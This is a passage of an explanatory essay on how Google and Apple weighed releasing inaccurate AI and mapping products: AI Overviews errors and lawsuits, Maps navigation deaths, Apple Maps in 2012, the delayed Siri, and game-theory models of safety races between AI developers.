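A single user who reads five overviews a day would see a wrong one every 20 days at an error rate of 1%, or about every other day at 9%, but would often not notice the error. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, caught one when he asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of his death. He noticed because he had just seen a news story about the death and a headline directly below the overview mentioned it. In Oliver's model, satisfaction depends on the performance that customers perceive, so an error that nobody notices does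 not disappoint anyone.

### Whether the errors cost Google users or revenue

There is no sign that people left Google Search in large numbers. Google said in July 2025 that more than 2 billion people used AI Overviews, and Agnoli and colleagues reported 2.5 billion a month in 2026. Google expanded the feature from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories by 2025. These numbers measure reach better than approval, because the overviews appear whether or not users ask for them. Some people dislike the overviews. Traffic to a "No AI" version of DuckDuckGo, a much smaller search engine, rose after Google announced more AI features for Search in May 2026 (related item in MacRumors, *Google Maps Adds Gemini AI-Powered 'Ask Maps' Feature and 3D Immersive Navigation*, 2026).

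Google's advertising revenue also kept growing, according to Xu and colleagues. It might have grown faster without the errors, and no study has isolated their effect over those two years. But a loss large enough to make Google regret the launch would probably show up in the revenue figures.

Overviews may have reduced the threat that chatbots posed to Google's advertising revenue. In a randomised experiment that Xu and colleagues describe, overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Most of that loss falls on the websites that would have received the visitors, while Google's own adverts still appear on the page, sometimes above the overview. The replacement effect is therefore weaker for an overview than for a separate chatbot without adverts. Overviews did not improve users' self-reported satisfaction in the experiment, although Google had reported higher satisfaction when it launched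 the feature.

Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over lost visitors and revenue. A federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled for Google in the autumn of 2026, according to *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026). Because the cases were not about accuracy, the ruling gave Google no new reason to worry about it.

### Lawsuits and disclaimers

A false AI overview can hurt people who never used the feature. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over an overview that allegedly said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had in fact sued other companies, according to techhelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. Google's search box also suggested phrases such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit". PPC Land quotes Justin Nielsen, one of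 the company's founders, as saying that customers who see a red flag like that are "damn near impossible to win back". Wolf River bears that loss. Unless a court makes Google pay or the publicity drives users away, the loss doesn't affect Google's decision to release a feature.

A German court has now shifted some of this burden to Google. On May 28, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction over overviews that had falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. The model had confused them with disreputable companies. German courts had previously treated search engines as intermediaries, liable only after being told of an obvious violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the Munich judges regarded overviews as Google's own content because the model writes new statements that the linked pages do not contain. The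 judges also reasoned that people need search engines to use the internet, but do not need overviews. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI text blindly. The judges disagreed, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). They considered an overview a self-contained statement for which Google was liable, even if a reader could disprove it with more research. They also pointed out that the feature would be much less useful if people generally considered it unreliable.

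Disclaimers have a limited effect, since people read overviews to avoid checking several websites themselves. Google warns in small print under overviews that AI can make mistakes, and asks readers to double-check. The Munich judges nevertheless found nothing in the overview to suggest that it might be unreliable. The German page may have looked different, or the judges may have given the small print no weight. The warning doesn't always work on readers either. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz (2026), a reporter who covers AI, admits to usually trusting whatever Google's AI answers, despite a boyfriend's pleas to "actually Google it".

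The ruling is not final. Google described the case as one of narrow, specific errors and said it would appeal. Two weeks before the ruling, another German court, in Hamm, had recognised a similar duty under unfair-competition law. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which is therefore likely to consider the question.

A Delaware judge ruled in July 2026 that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck could proceed with a defamation case against Google. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the case concerns Bard, which allegedly produced false accusations of sexual assault. The judge applied ordinary defamation precedents and left new questions about AI for later. Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta and then dropped it.

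None of this has visibly slowed the spread of AI Overviews. Google removed particular answers after bad publicity, and the false statements about the Munich publishers had disappeared before the court ruled. The European Commission and Britain's competition regulator have also examined the feature, but Xu and colleagues link that scrutiny to publishers' lost traffic and income, so it may do little to make the answers more accurate.

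Google holds overviews back on some subjects. In the sample of trending queries, they appeared for 7.5% of searches about politics and 26.6% of searches about health. The difference may partly reflect how people phrase their searches, since questions trigger overviews much more often than names do. Still, the lower rate for politics is more consistent with concern about public controversy than with concern mainly about physical harm, which would probably have made Google stricter about health.

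### When directions are wrong

Users are more likely to notice an error in Maps than most errors in Search because they soon see the place for themselves. Someone who drives to a restaurant listed as open and finds it closed knows at once that Google was wrong. We might therefore expect the same error rate to disappoint more people in Maps than in Search, and some of the errors in Maps are also dangerous.

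Philip Paxson drowned on September 30, 2022, after his car went off a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina. His family sued Google for negligence a year later, alleging that he had been following Google Maps (Schoenbaum, 2023). In September 2020, another resident had used the app's "suggest an edit" feature to warn Google that it was sending drivers over the bridge. Google confirmed two months later that it had received the report and was reviewing it, but the family alleges that the company took no further action. A Google spokesperson expressed sympathy and said the company's goal was to provide accurate routes.

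Three men died in India in 2024 at an unfinished bridge that had partly collapsed in floods. Police believed that Google Maps had directed the men there. There were no barricades or warning signs, and the police complaint named four engineers from the state's road department and an unidentified Google Maps official, according to a BBC report in the AI Incident Database. In 2011, a court rejected a claim against Google by a woman in Utah who had followed walking directions onto a busy highway, where a car hit her. Outlook Business' *Google Maps' Wrong Direction in UP Accident Triggers Accountability Debate* explains that the court rejected the claim because she and Google had no direct legal relationship.

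There is no indication that a language model was involved in any of these cases. In Hickory, Google allegedly failed to update its map despite a warning, and a better model would not have helped unless Google had acted on that warning. The cases still show that Google had good reason to be careful about adding generated text to an app that people follow while driving. But part of the blame for a missing bridge falls on whoever maintains the road, which limits the damage to Google's reputation.

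### Gemini in Maps

Google first tested generative AI in Maps on a small group. In early 2024, it offered suggestions of places to visit to selected Local Guides in the United States, volunteers who contribute reviews and corrections. Google called this an "early access experiment" in *A new way to discover places with generative AI in Maps*. In November 2025, it added Gemini to driving directions as a voice assistant, and in early 2026 it extended the assistant to walking and cycling.

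According to Fortune (2025), the navigation assistant's answers about places come from Google's database of about 250 million locations. If a driver asks for a pharmacy on the way, the model can take the name, address and opening hours from a record and only has to put them into a sentence. This gives it fewer chances to invent details, though the answer can still be wrong if the record is out of date or the model picks the wrong one. Google also promised safeguards to keep the assistant from sending drivers down the wrong road. A reviewer for Tech Brew (2026) tried the assistant on foot and by bicycle, and found it chatty and perhaps better at trivia than at navigation.

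In March 2026, Google launched Ask Maps, which answers much more open-ended questions. *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a table for four at seven o'clock with "a cozy aesthetic", somewhere convenient for friends coming from another part of town. A database can store opening hours, but the model has to judge from reviews and other descriptions whether a restaurant is cosy. Ask Maps uses information about more than 300 million places and what the user has searched for or saved. It started on phones in the United States and India, and Google added food ordering and live public transport information in August.

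A reviewer at Droid Life found that Ask Maps wrongly described a local bar, Jerry's Tavern, as selling pizza. The owner had made pizza during the pandemic at a different bar, and Gemini had apparently combined old references to it with the new business. Ask Maps also placed the tavern in the wrong part of town. Another error involved a restaurant that had been closed for almost two years.

The model made a similar mistake in the Munich case, where it attached true information about one business to another. The Ask Maps error might send a customer to a place that has no pizza, while the Search error produced a false accusation of fraud that readers could not quickly check. Tying answers to real documents does not prevent this kind of error, because each piece of information may be correct for some business. A database that lists every place separately should make it less likely.

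Google took about a year to move generated answers in Search from a public experiment to everyone in the United States, while the equivalent step in Maps took about two years. This fits the idea that Google is more careful where users notice errors and can get hurt. But competition could explain the difference just as well, because ChatGPT and Bing chat were competing directly with Search, and Google had less reason to fear that a chatbot would replace Maps.

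The order of releases within Maps is more informative, because the competition there was much the same throughout. Google showed caution more by limiting what the model could do than by delaying when people could use it. It released Gemini for driving, the most dangerous setting, four months before it launched Ask Maps, but tied the assistant's answers about places to the database. It later allowed freer answers for tasks such as choosing a restaurant.

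Google did not set as clear a limit in Search, where overviews appeared for nearly all of the health questions that Agnoli and colleagues asked. Bad medical advice can injure someone, as can directions over a missing bridge. But a crash leaves a record of the route and can damage Google's reputation, whereas a patient who follows the wrong diet or ignores a blood test may never connect the harm with something they read on Google.

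## Apple's flawed Maps and delayed Siri

A company with an unfinished product can release it too early or promise it too early, and Apple has done both. In September 2012 it replaced Google's maps on the iPhone with its own, which put towns in the wrong place. In June 2024 it announced a far more capable version of Siri, its voice assistant, but took 27 months to release it. Tim Cook was chief executive both times, and throughout that period customers knew Apple for products that worked. Comparing the two cases gives a rough idea of which mistake does more harm to a company with that reputation.

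### Why Apple dropped Google's maps

The iPhone's Maps app had used Google's data since 2007. By 2012, Android phones gave free spoken turn-by-turn directions, while iPhone users had to look at the screen and step through the directions by hand. Apple pushed Google for the feature, according to an All Things D report that AppleInsider summarises. Google wanted to put its brand in the app and add Latitude, its location-sharing service, but Apple refused both. Android had 51% of the smartphone market to Apple's 32%, according to comScore figures quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, so Apple had good reason not to let its main rival decide what the iPhone's maps could do.

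Apple could still have waited a year and used the time to improve its own maps, because its contract with Google had that long to run, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reportedly Had Over a Year Left on Maps Contract with Google* (2012). Gruber (2012), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, explained why waiting was risky. Apple makes big changes to iOS, the iPhone's operating system, only once a year, in the autumn. The contract would probably have run out in the middle of 2013, between two of those releases. Apple would then have had to accept whatever terms Google demanded or change its maps in a hurry. It would also have gone another year without spoken directions.

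### What was wrong with the new maps

Apple released iOS 6, with its own maps, on September 19, 2012. MacRumors (2012) listed some of the many errors that users quickly reported to the BBC. Stratford-upon-Avon and Solihull were missing. Clouds hid parts of Scotland in the satellite images, and a furniture museum appeared to be in a river. A search for Manchester United led to Sale United, a community team for ages five and up. Apple had also marked Airfield Park in Dublin as an airport, and Irish officials contacted the company about it.

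One error put people in danger by placing the Australian town of Mildura in the middle of a national park, about 70 km from its real location. The park has no water supply, and temperatures there can reach 46°C. On December 10, police in the state of Victoria warned drivers not to rely on Apple Maps to reach Mildura. According to Victoria Police's *Police concerned with Apple iOS 6 mapping system* (2012), some motorists had spent up to 24 hours without food or water and had walked long distances over dangerous ground to get a phone signal. Fortune (2012) reported that police had rescued at least four people.

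The mistake probably began in Australia's gazetteer, the official list of the country's place names. The Register (2012) found that it has two entries for Mildura, one for the town and one for "Mildura Rural City", whose coordinates are in the park. If Apple used the second entry, its map matched a real source but was still dangerous, like Google's later overview about eating rocks.

### The apology and the departures

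Cook apologised nine days after the release in an open letter, which MacStories' *Tim Cook Writes Open Letter To Customers, Apologizes For Maps ‘Frustration’* reproduces. He said Apple was "extremely sorry" and had fallen short of its commitment to customers. He suggested that they download Bing, MapQuest or Waze, or use Google's or Nokia's maps through their websites, until Apple had improved its own. Companies rarely send customers to competitors, but Apple made its money from the phone, not the map, so it could accept less use of the app if that kept people happy with their iPhones.

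On October 29, Apple announced that Scott Forstall, who ran iPhone software, would leave. Apple (2012) presented this as part of a reorganisation to increase collaboration. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had asked Forstall to resign after he refused to sign the apology, according to CBS News' *Apple exec refused to apologize for Maps*. This was the latest of his clashes with other executives, so Maps may have prompted his departure without being the only cause. A month later, Eddy Cue, who had taken over Maps and Siri, fired Richard Williamson, who managed the Maps team, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek story cited in Elmer-DeWitt's (2012) *A second head rolls in the wake of Apple’s map debacle*.

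Apple's executives say they did not know how bad the maps were. "The product wasn't ready, and we thought it was", Cook told staff in April 2026, explaining that Apple had tested it too locally. He called the launch his "first really big mistake" as chief executive (MacRumors, *Tim Cook Calls Apple Maps Launch His 'First Really Big Mistake'*, 2026). Cue gave a similar explanation ten years earlier, in an interview described in *This Apple Exec Opens Up About the Differences Between Cook and Jobs* (Reisinger, 2016). He said the maps of Cupertino, where Apple has its headquarters, were "pretty darn good", but the company had no way to try the product on large numbers of people elsewhere. Apple was known for keeping unreleased products secret, but since 2014 it has let the public test early versions of its operating systems. Cue said Maps was the reason.

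Both men had a motive to give this account, because misjudging a product looks better than knowingly releasing a bad one. If the account is true, Apple wrongly thought Maps was unlikely to fail, so we can learn little from its release about how much risk Apple was willing to take.

### An entrant held to Google's standard

Apple was new to mapping and had no record of accurate maps, but people didn't make the allowances they might make for an entrant, because Apple had replaced Google's maps with its own under the same name. They opened the app expecting it to work as it had the day before. Simon Willison made this point the day after the release in *Why is everyone so obsessed with picking faults with Apple’s new maps* (2012), calling the change "a huge regression" in one of the most-used apps on many people's phones. He wrote that in Britain he could no longer type in a simple address and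 trust the result.

In terms of expectation disconfirmation, Google's accuracy had set the expectation against which users judged the performance of Apple's data. Apple would have had an easier time if it had offered its maps as a separate app and let people keep the old one. Instead, it replaced the old app, and more than 100 million devices were running the new maps by the time Cook apologised. A company's own record therefore matters less to accuracy expectations when it replaces a product that people already use, because they compare the new product with the old one.

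### How long the damage lasted

Google released its own maps app for the iPhone in December 2012, and people downloaded it more than 10 million times in 48 hours (Fortune, 2013). The number of iOS 6 users then rose by 29%, according to MacRumors' *Apple Maps Now Used Three Times More Than Google Maps on iPhone* (2015). This suggests that some people had put off updating because of Apple's maps, though Christmas sales of new iPhones probably account for part of the rise.

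Within a year, most American iPhone owners were using Apple's maps anyway. Later figures are harder to reconcile; *How Many People Use Google Maps Compared to Apple Maps?* (O'Beirne, 2021) collects several of them.

| Date | What the figure measures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2013 | US iPhone owners using each service | 35 million for Apple, about 6 million for Google |
| 2015 | Apple's own count of use on iPhones and iPads | more than three times its nearest competitor |
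| 2016 | favourite map app of about 2,000 US adults | seven times as many chose Google |
| May 2018 | mobile users worldwide | 5.5% used Apple Maps |
| 2021 | O'Beirne's estimate for US adults with iPhones | 54–58% used Apple Maps each month |

The first row comes from comScore data and a calculation by The Guardian, both quoted by Gruber (2013). The figure is nearly six in ten US iPhone owners, according to Computerworld's *Once-pilloried Apple Maps gets the last laugh* (2013), about the same share O'Beirne estimated eight years later. So US use recovered quickly and then stayed level.

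Use is a poor measure of trust because Apple Maps comes with the phone and, at least until 2021, owners could not choose a different default. The 2016 survey of favourites is a better measure, but it included Android owners, who could not get Apple's app. Suppose half of the people surveyed had iPhones and every Android owner chose Google. A ratio of seven to one would then mean that only about a quarter of iPhone owners preferred Apple's maps, four years after the launch. O'Beirne warns that little is known about how the survey was done, and some of those people may have preferred Google's maps simply because they were still better. Still, the gap between use and preference suggests that many people used Apple Maps largely because it was the default.

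In February 2026 the European Commission declined to regulate Apple Maps as an important gateway between businesses and consumers, partly because relatively few people in the EU use it (European Commission's *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026)). Apple had argued that the service was not an important gateway. Two months later, Cook told staff that Apple Maps was "the best map app on the planet".

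Maps does not appear to have hurt iPhone sales. The iPhone 5 went on sale two days after the new maps appeared, and Apple sold more than 5 million in three days. It sold 47.8 million iPhones in the last quarter of 2012, up from 37 million a year earlier. Someone who disliked the maps could install another app and keep the phone. Apple's shares did fall, from a record close of $702 on the day iOS 6 came out to about $390 the following April. But investors were worried about slower growth, lower profit margins and competition from Samsung, and it is unclear how much of the fall, if any, was due to Maps.

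### False headlines on the iPhone

Apple's first embarrassment with generative AI came from a minor feature, launched in late 2024, that used a language model to condense several notifications into one short line. In December, the BBC complained about a summary under its name that falsely said Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering a health insurance executive in New York, had shot himself. Another summary said Luke Littler had won the world darts championship before the final had taken place.

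The model got headlines wrong even though it had the real ones as input, much as Bing had with Gap's financial results. Apple had put the summaries on people's lock screens, where they were used to seeing headlines written by editors. The errors could also hurt the BBC's reputation, since its logo appeared next to them. Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly. In January 2025, it suspended them for news and entertainment apps, and later that year it brought them back with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning.

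### The Siri that Apple advertised

Apple promised much more with the new Siri. At its developer conference in June 2024, it said Siri would soon draw on a person's own messages, emails and files, and carry out tasks inside apps. In one demonstration, a user asked when her mother's flight would land, and Siri found the flight in an email and looked up its arrival time. Apple then used the feature to sell the iPhone 16. In a television advert, the actor Bella Ramsey asked Siri for the name of a man Ramsey had met with at a café months earlier.

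Apple meant to release the new Siri features with iOS 18, but was "struggling with the underlying technology", according to PhoneArena's *New and smarter Siri AI now lives inside Dynamic Island*. On March 7, 2025, Apple said the work was taking longer than expected and that the features would arrive "in the coming year". It also withdrew its Siri advert featuring Bella Ramsey.

That June, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said the company had built a working first version but could not make it reliable enough, so it had decided to move to a second design it had also been developing. The first version combined a system for familiar commands, such as setting a timer, with one based on a language model. Robby Walker, who then ran the Siri team, reportedly told his staff in March that the new features worked properly between two-thirds and 80% of the time. He added that the delay was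 worse because Apple had already shown the features to the public.

That success rate does not look hopeless compared with the 85% that AI Overviews scored on Oumi's hard questions in October 2025. But a mistaken overview only gives someone bad information, while an assistant that can act inside apps might send a message to the wrong person. Siri was also already on every iPhone, so a bad replacement would have repeated what happened with Maps. Federighi's explanation is what we would expect if Apple was cautious for this reason, but also if it had failed to build what it advertised. Both are probably true. No public evidence shows that Maps or the false headlines influenced the decision.

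### Google's models and the release of 2026

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's models on Google's Gemini. They did not disclose the financial terms, according to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, but NeuralNow's blog post *The New Siri Runs on Google Gemini* (2026) puts the reported price at about $1 billion a year. Apple accepted dependence on Google this time to get a better product, although in 2012 it had accepted worse maps to stop depending on Google.

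Apple presented the result, Siri AI, in June 2026 and released it on September 14 as part of iOS 27. Apple says people make more than 2.5 billion Siri requests a day, according to PhoneArena, but it did not switch them all to the new version at once. iGeeksBlog's *Siri AI is finally here in iOS 27* explains that Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro or later, and that owners must opt in and join a waiting list. Some got access within minutes, while others waited for days. Siri AI launched in English, with five more languages planned for October, according to Mendes's *Siri AI launches in English this month* (2026).

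Unlike with Maps in 2012, Apple labelled the new Siri a beta, or test version, and let people in gradually through a waiting list. Early errors would therefore reach fewer people, and only those who had asked for access. Apple may also have needed the waiting list to keep its servers from overloading. But it weakened the beta label by promising, in *WWDC26* (2026), a Siri that was "profoundly more intelligent, knowledgeable, and capable".

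When iOS 27 came out, Siri AI was available on Macs in the European Union but not on iPhones or iPads. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, and said regulators had rejected its proposals for launching Siri AI while safely supporting rival assistants (Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026)). The dispute was about access for competitors, so the delay does not show whether Apple thought the product was good enough.

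By then, other companies had offered chatbots widely for years. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* discussed whether the new Siri restored Apple's credibility in AI or merely let it catch up. In November, Chawake (2026) argued in *Apple’s AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead* that Apple's slow release cycle could leave it behind again with agents, which carry out longer tasks for a user.

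### Which mistake cost more

The Siri delay led to legal costs that had no equivalent for Maps. Within two weeks of Apple announcing the delay in March 2025, iPhone buyers had sued it for false advertising. NeuralNow reports that Apple agreed in May 2026 to settle for roughly $250 million. Apple's annual revenue was more than $416 billion (Petrone, 2026), so the settlement would equal about five hours of sales. Shareholders sued separately in June 2025, claiming that Apple had misled them about Siri and that its shares had lost about $900 billion in value. New American tariffs had also pushed the shares down over that period.

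The market's immediate reaction is also hard to interpret. Apple's shares fell almost 5% on the first trading day after it announced the delay, but the Nasdaq fell 4% the same day. By April 2026, with the new Siri still unreleased, the company was worth about $4 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Apple CEO Tim Cook is stepping down*. Its iPhone revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 23% higher than a year earlier. Apple might have sold more phones with a better Siri, but the delay clearly did not drive away large numbers of customers.

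Executives lost responsibilities in both cases. In March 2025, Cook reportedly took Siri away from John Giannandrea, Apple's head of AI, and gave it to Mike Rockwell, who had led work on the Vision Pro headset. That December, Apple announced that Giannandrea would retire. Cook handed over to John Ternus as CEO in September 2026, after 15 years in the job, but nothing ties that change to Siri.

Neither mistake did Apple much measurable financial harm, though the harm from the broken promise about Siri is better documented. The two mistakes affected users differently. The flawed maps left drivers stranded in a desert park, while the delayed Siri left people with a phone that lacked a feature they had paid for. If Apple had released the first version of Siri on time, it might have avoided the lawsuits, but users might have sent wrong messages and missed flights because of its errors.

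An early announcement makes that more tempting. In the first section's arithmetic, a firm releases a product now if the gain G exceeds the expected loss p × L. Once it has promised the product by a certain date, waiting brings an extra cost, D, in lawsuits, refunds and lost credibility. Releasing now then pays if

G + D > p × L

The product is no safer, but the firm can justify accepting a higher chance of failure. Apple waited anyway, which suggests that it either expected a serious failure or had nothing it could release. The choice would have been easier if Apple had announced nothing in 2024. Competition may explain the early announcement, since investors were asking what Apple would do about ChatGPT, but the company has never given that reason. Earlier that year, Apple had abandoned its plan to build a car after about a decade of work. It had never announced the car, so it had no buyers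 to compensate.

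## What race models and studies of competition show about caution

The people who sued Apple over Siri had bought its phones or its shares. Most of the other failures described so far also hurt the company that made the product or its users. Advanced AI could seriously harm people who neither make nor use it. A company worried about its reputation has less reason to prevent that harm, and competition may lead it to take even less care. Researchers have studied the effect of competition using mathematical models, a paid experiment and records from a scientific field where researchers race to publish first.

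### Harm to people who are not customers

People who were never a company's customers cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which could injure pedestrians as well as the drivers who had chosen the car. Economists call the harm to pedestrians a negative externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it.

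The customer for an AI product and the person it puts at risk can have quite separate interests, whereas repairing a car's brakes protects both the customer and others on the road. For example, courts may buy software that estimates how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial, but the defendant suffers if the estimates are biased. Askell and colleagues also mention harms too diffuse to pin on one company, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, and harms to future generations, who cannot punish the companies responsible.

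Disasters raise a further problem, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could gain $1 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage. The company's expected loss is at most $500 million, which is less than its gain, so it releases the model even though the expected damage to everyone is $5 billion.

Customers also struggle to judge how safe an AI system is, much as passengers cannot judge aviation software. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method if the first failure is catastrophic. Developers may not know how safe their systems are either, since they cannot test every possible input and have trouble explaining what their models do.

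### A race with one winner

A company could neglect harm to outsiders even if it had no competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines the added effect of competition. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model has no customers and considers only which team succeeds first and whether its AI causes a disaster.

Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

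The maximum µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point, which rarely changes the result. If µ is 0.5, a team without precautions beats any team that takes full precautions, however skilled.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

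The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains (ε/µ) × s × e. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

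s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions. Safety therefore rises with the importance of skill and falls with hostility and the number of teams.

For two fully hostile teams (e = 1) with µ = 2, the formula gives s = 1, so there is no risk of disaster. If team A's capability is 1.6 and team B's is 1.2, and each team learns only its own figure, then in equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability. Team A chooses 0.8 and wins, with a 20% chance of disaster. If both figures are public, team A knows that team B could score 1.2 by dropping all its precautions. To stay ahead, team A has to cut its safety to 0.4, which raises the chance of disaster to 60%.

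Team A wins in all three cases, so the teams give up safety without changing who comes first. In this race to the bottom, each team cuts precautions because the others might, and they all end up with less safety than they would have chosen together.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the following chances of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
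| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Hostility of 0.5 instead of 1 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Skill matters less (µ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With hostility of 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

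The researchers were surprised to find that ignorance is never more dangerous than the other two cases. A team that does not know how close its rivals are cannot react to them. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT may be an example of a company reacting to a rival, if Reuters' sources were right that Altman rushed it out after hearing about Anthropic's chatbot. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements. They recommend reducing hostility, for example by sharing technology or merging projects.

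The teams in this model risk disaster even though it would deprive them of everything they could have won. Their payoffs don't include harm to bystanders, so making that harm worse would not make them more careful.

### Safe and unsafe developers

Companies usually earn money before a race is over. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes these earnings in a model where developers choose between safe and unsafe work over many rounds. Whoever is faster in a round earns a small benefit, b, and whoever is first to finish all W rounds wins a large prize, B. If two developers finish together, they share the prize.

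In this model, safe developers pay a cost, c, each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid the cost and move at a higher speed, s, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. The chance of a setback is p for a developer who is always unsafe and p/2 for one who is unsafe half the time. An inspector may also catch an unsafe developer, who then earns nothing for the round.

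Han and colleagues modelled developers as a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than calculate the best choice. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then copy their rival's last move.

If the end of the race is near, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Suppose that unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast and that p is 60%. Ignoring the small amounts, and counting the whole prize won at safe speed as 1 per round, a developer earns on average:

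| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize 1.5 times as fast but keeps it only 40% of the time, which gives 0.6. Two unsafe developers split that 0.6 and get 0.3 each. Each developer does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, yet both would earn more if both were safe, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

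Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when

p > 1 − 1/s

But players who copy success end up safe only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 comes from adding up what a developer earns against one safe rival and one unsafe rival. Before accounting for speed and risk, a safe developer earns half a prize in total and an unsafe one earns one and a half, or three times as much.

With s = 1.5, the thresholds for the chance of a setback are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, a setback is so likely that developers are safe without outside pressure. Below 33%, they are unsafe and earn more that way. Between the two, they would all earn more by being safe but end up unsafe, so this is where the researchers think regulation is needed.

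Voluntary commitments should help in the same middle range, but the kind needed depends on p. If p is between 67% and 78%, a developer that expects its rival to be safe earns more by being safe too. It cuts corners only if it fears the rival will, so a believable promise could be enough. If p is between 33% and 67%, a developer earns more by breaking its promise (0.6 instead of 0.5 in the table, for example), so the commitment also needs inspection and a penalty.

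Adding players who copy their rivals does not solve the problem when the race is close to its end, since it left both thresholds unchanged. This is discouraging for safety rules that depend on what rivals do, such as Anthropic's, though real companies can talk to each other, unlike the players in the model.

In a long enough race, earnings in each round matter more than the prize, and the safe strategies win even with p at 60%. If the model is right, the same company might be careful when it expects to sell products for decades but reckless when it thinks the race will end in a year.

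Han and colleagues argue that safety rules would reduce welfare when p is below 33%, but they measure welfare by the players' average earnings. Their results also hold when the players share the damage from a setback. However, if much of the damage fell on people outside the race, unsafe work could be profitable for every developer and still be bad for society.

### How safety could pay

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, agree that competition can cause a race to the bottom, but they ask why this does not happen in every industry where speed is valuable. Drug companies, for example, also want to reach the market first. The most plausible explanation, they argue, is that regulation, industry standards, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the company that sells them, which raises the "bottom" to a level that people generally accept.

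The pressures that make companies cautious in other industries also apply to AI companies, though according to a 2019 paper they were weaker in AI. Customers may pay more for a safer system. Courts can make a company pay for harm, including harm to people who aren't its customers, and regulators can act before anyone gets hurt. The paper treats companies as if they cared only about profit, which it describes as a worst case because employees also care about how their products affect people.

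They then list five conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety. Four of them correspond to the payoffs in the table above, and the fifth is about what each developer expects the other to do.

| Condition | What it would mean in the example |
| --- | --- |
| High trust | each developer expects the other to be safe |
| Shared upside | two safe developers earn well above 0.5 each |
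| Low exposure | a safe developer with an unsafe rival still earns something |
| Low advantage | an unsafe developer with a safe rival earns less than 0.6 |
| Shared downside | two unsafe developers earn less than 0.3 each |

Trust alone would not be enough in this example, because a developer that is sure its rival will be safe can still earn more by being unsafe. A fine of more than 0.1 for being unsafe would make safety the best choice for a developer that trusts its rival, but a modest fine would not be enough without trust.

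Askell and colleagues suggest that companies work together on shared research problems and open more of their development to oversight. The finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous is about knowing how capable rivals are. Openness that proves a company is keeping its safety promises should have the opposite effect, but in practice it may be hard for the company to prove this without also revealing its capabilities.

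Companies that agree on safety can still compete on everything else. This also matters legally, because antitrust law exists to stop companies from colluding at their customers' expense.

### Assumptions behind the disagreement

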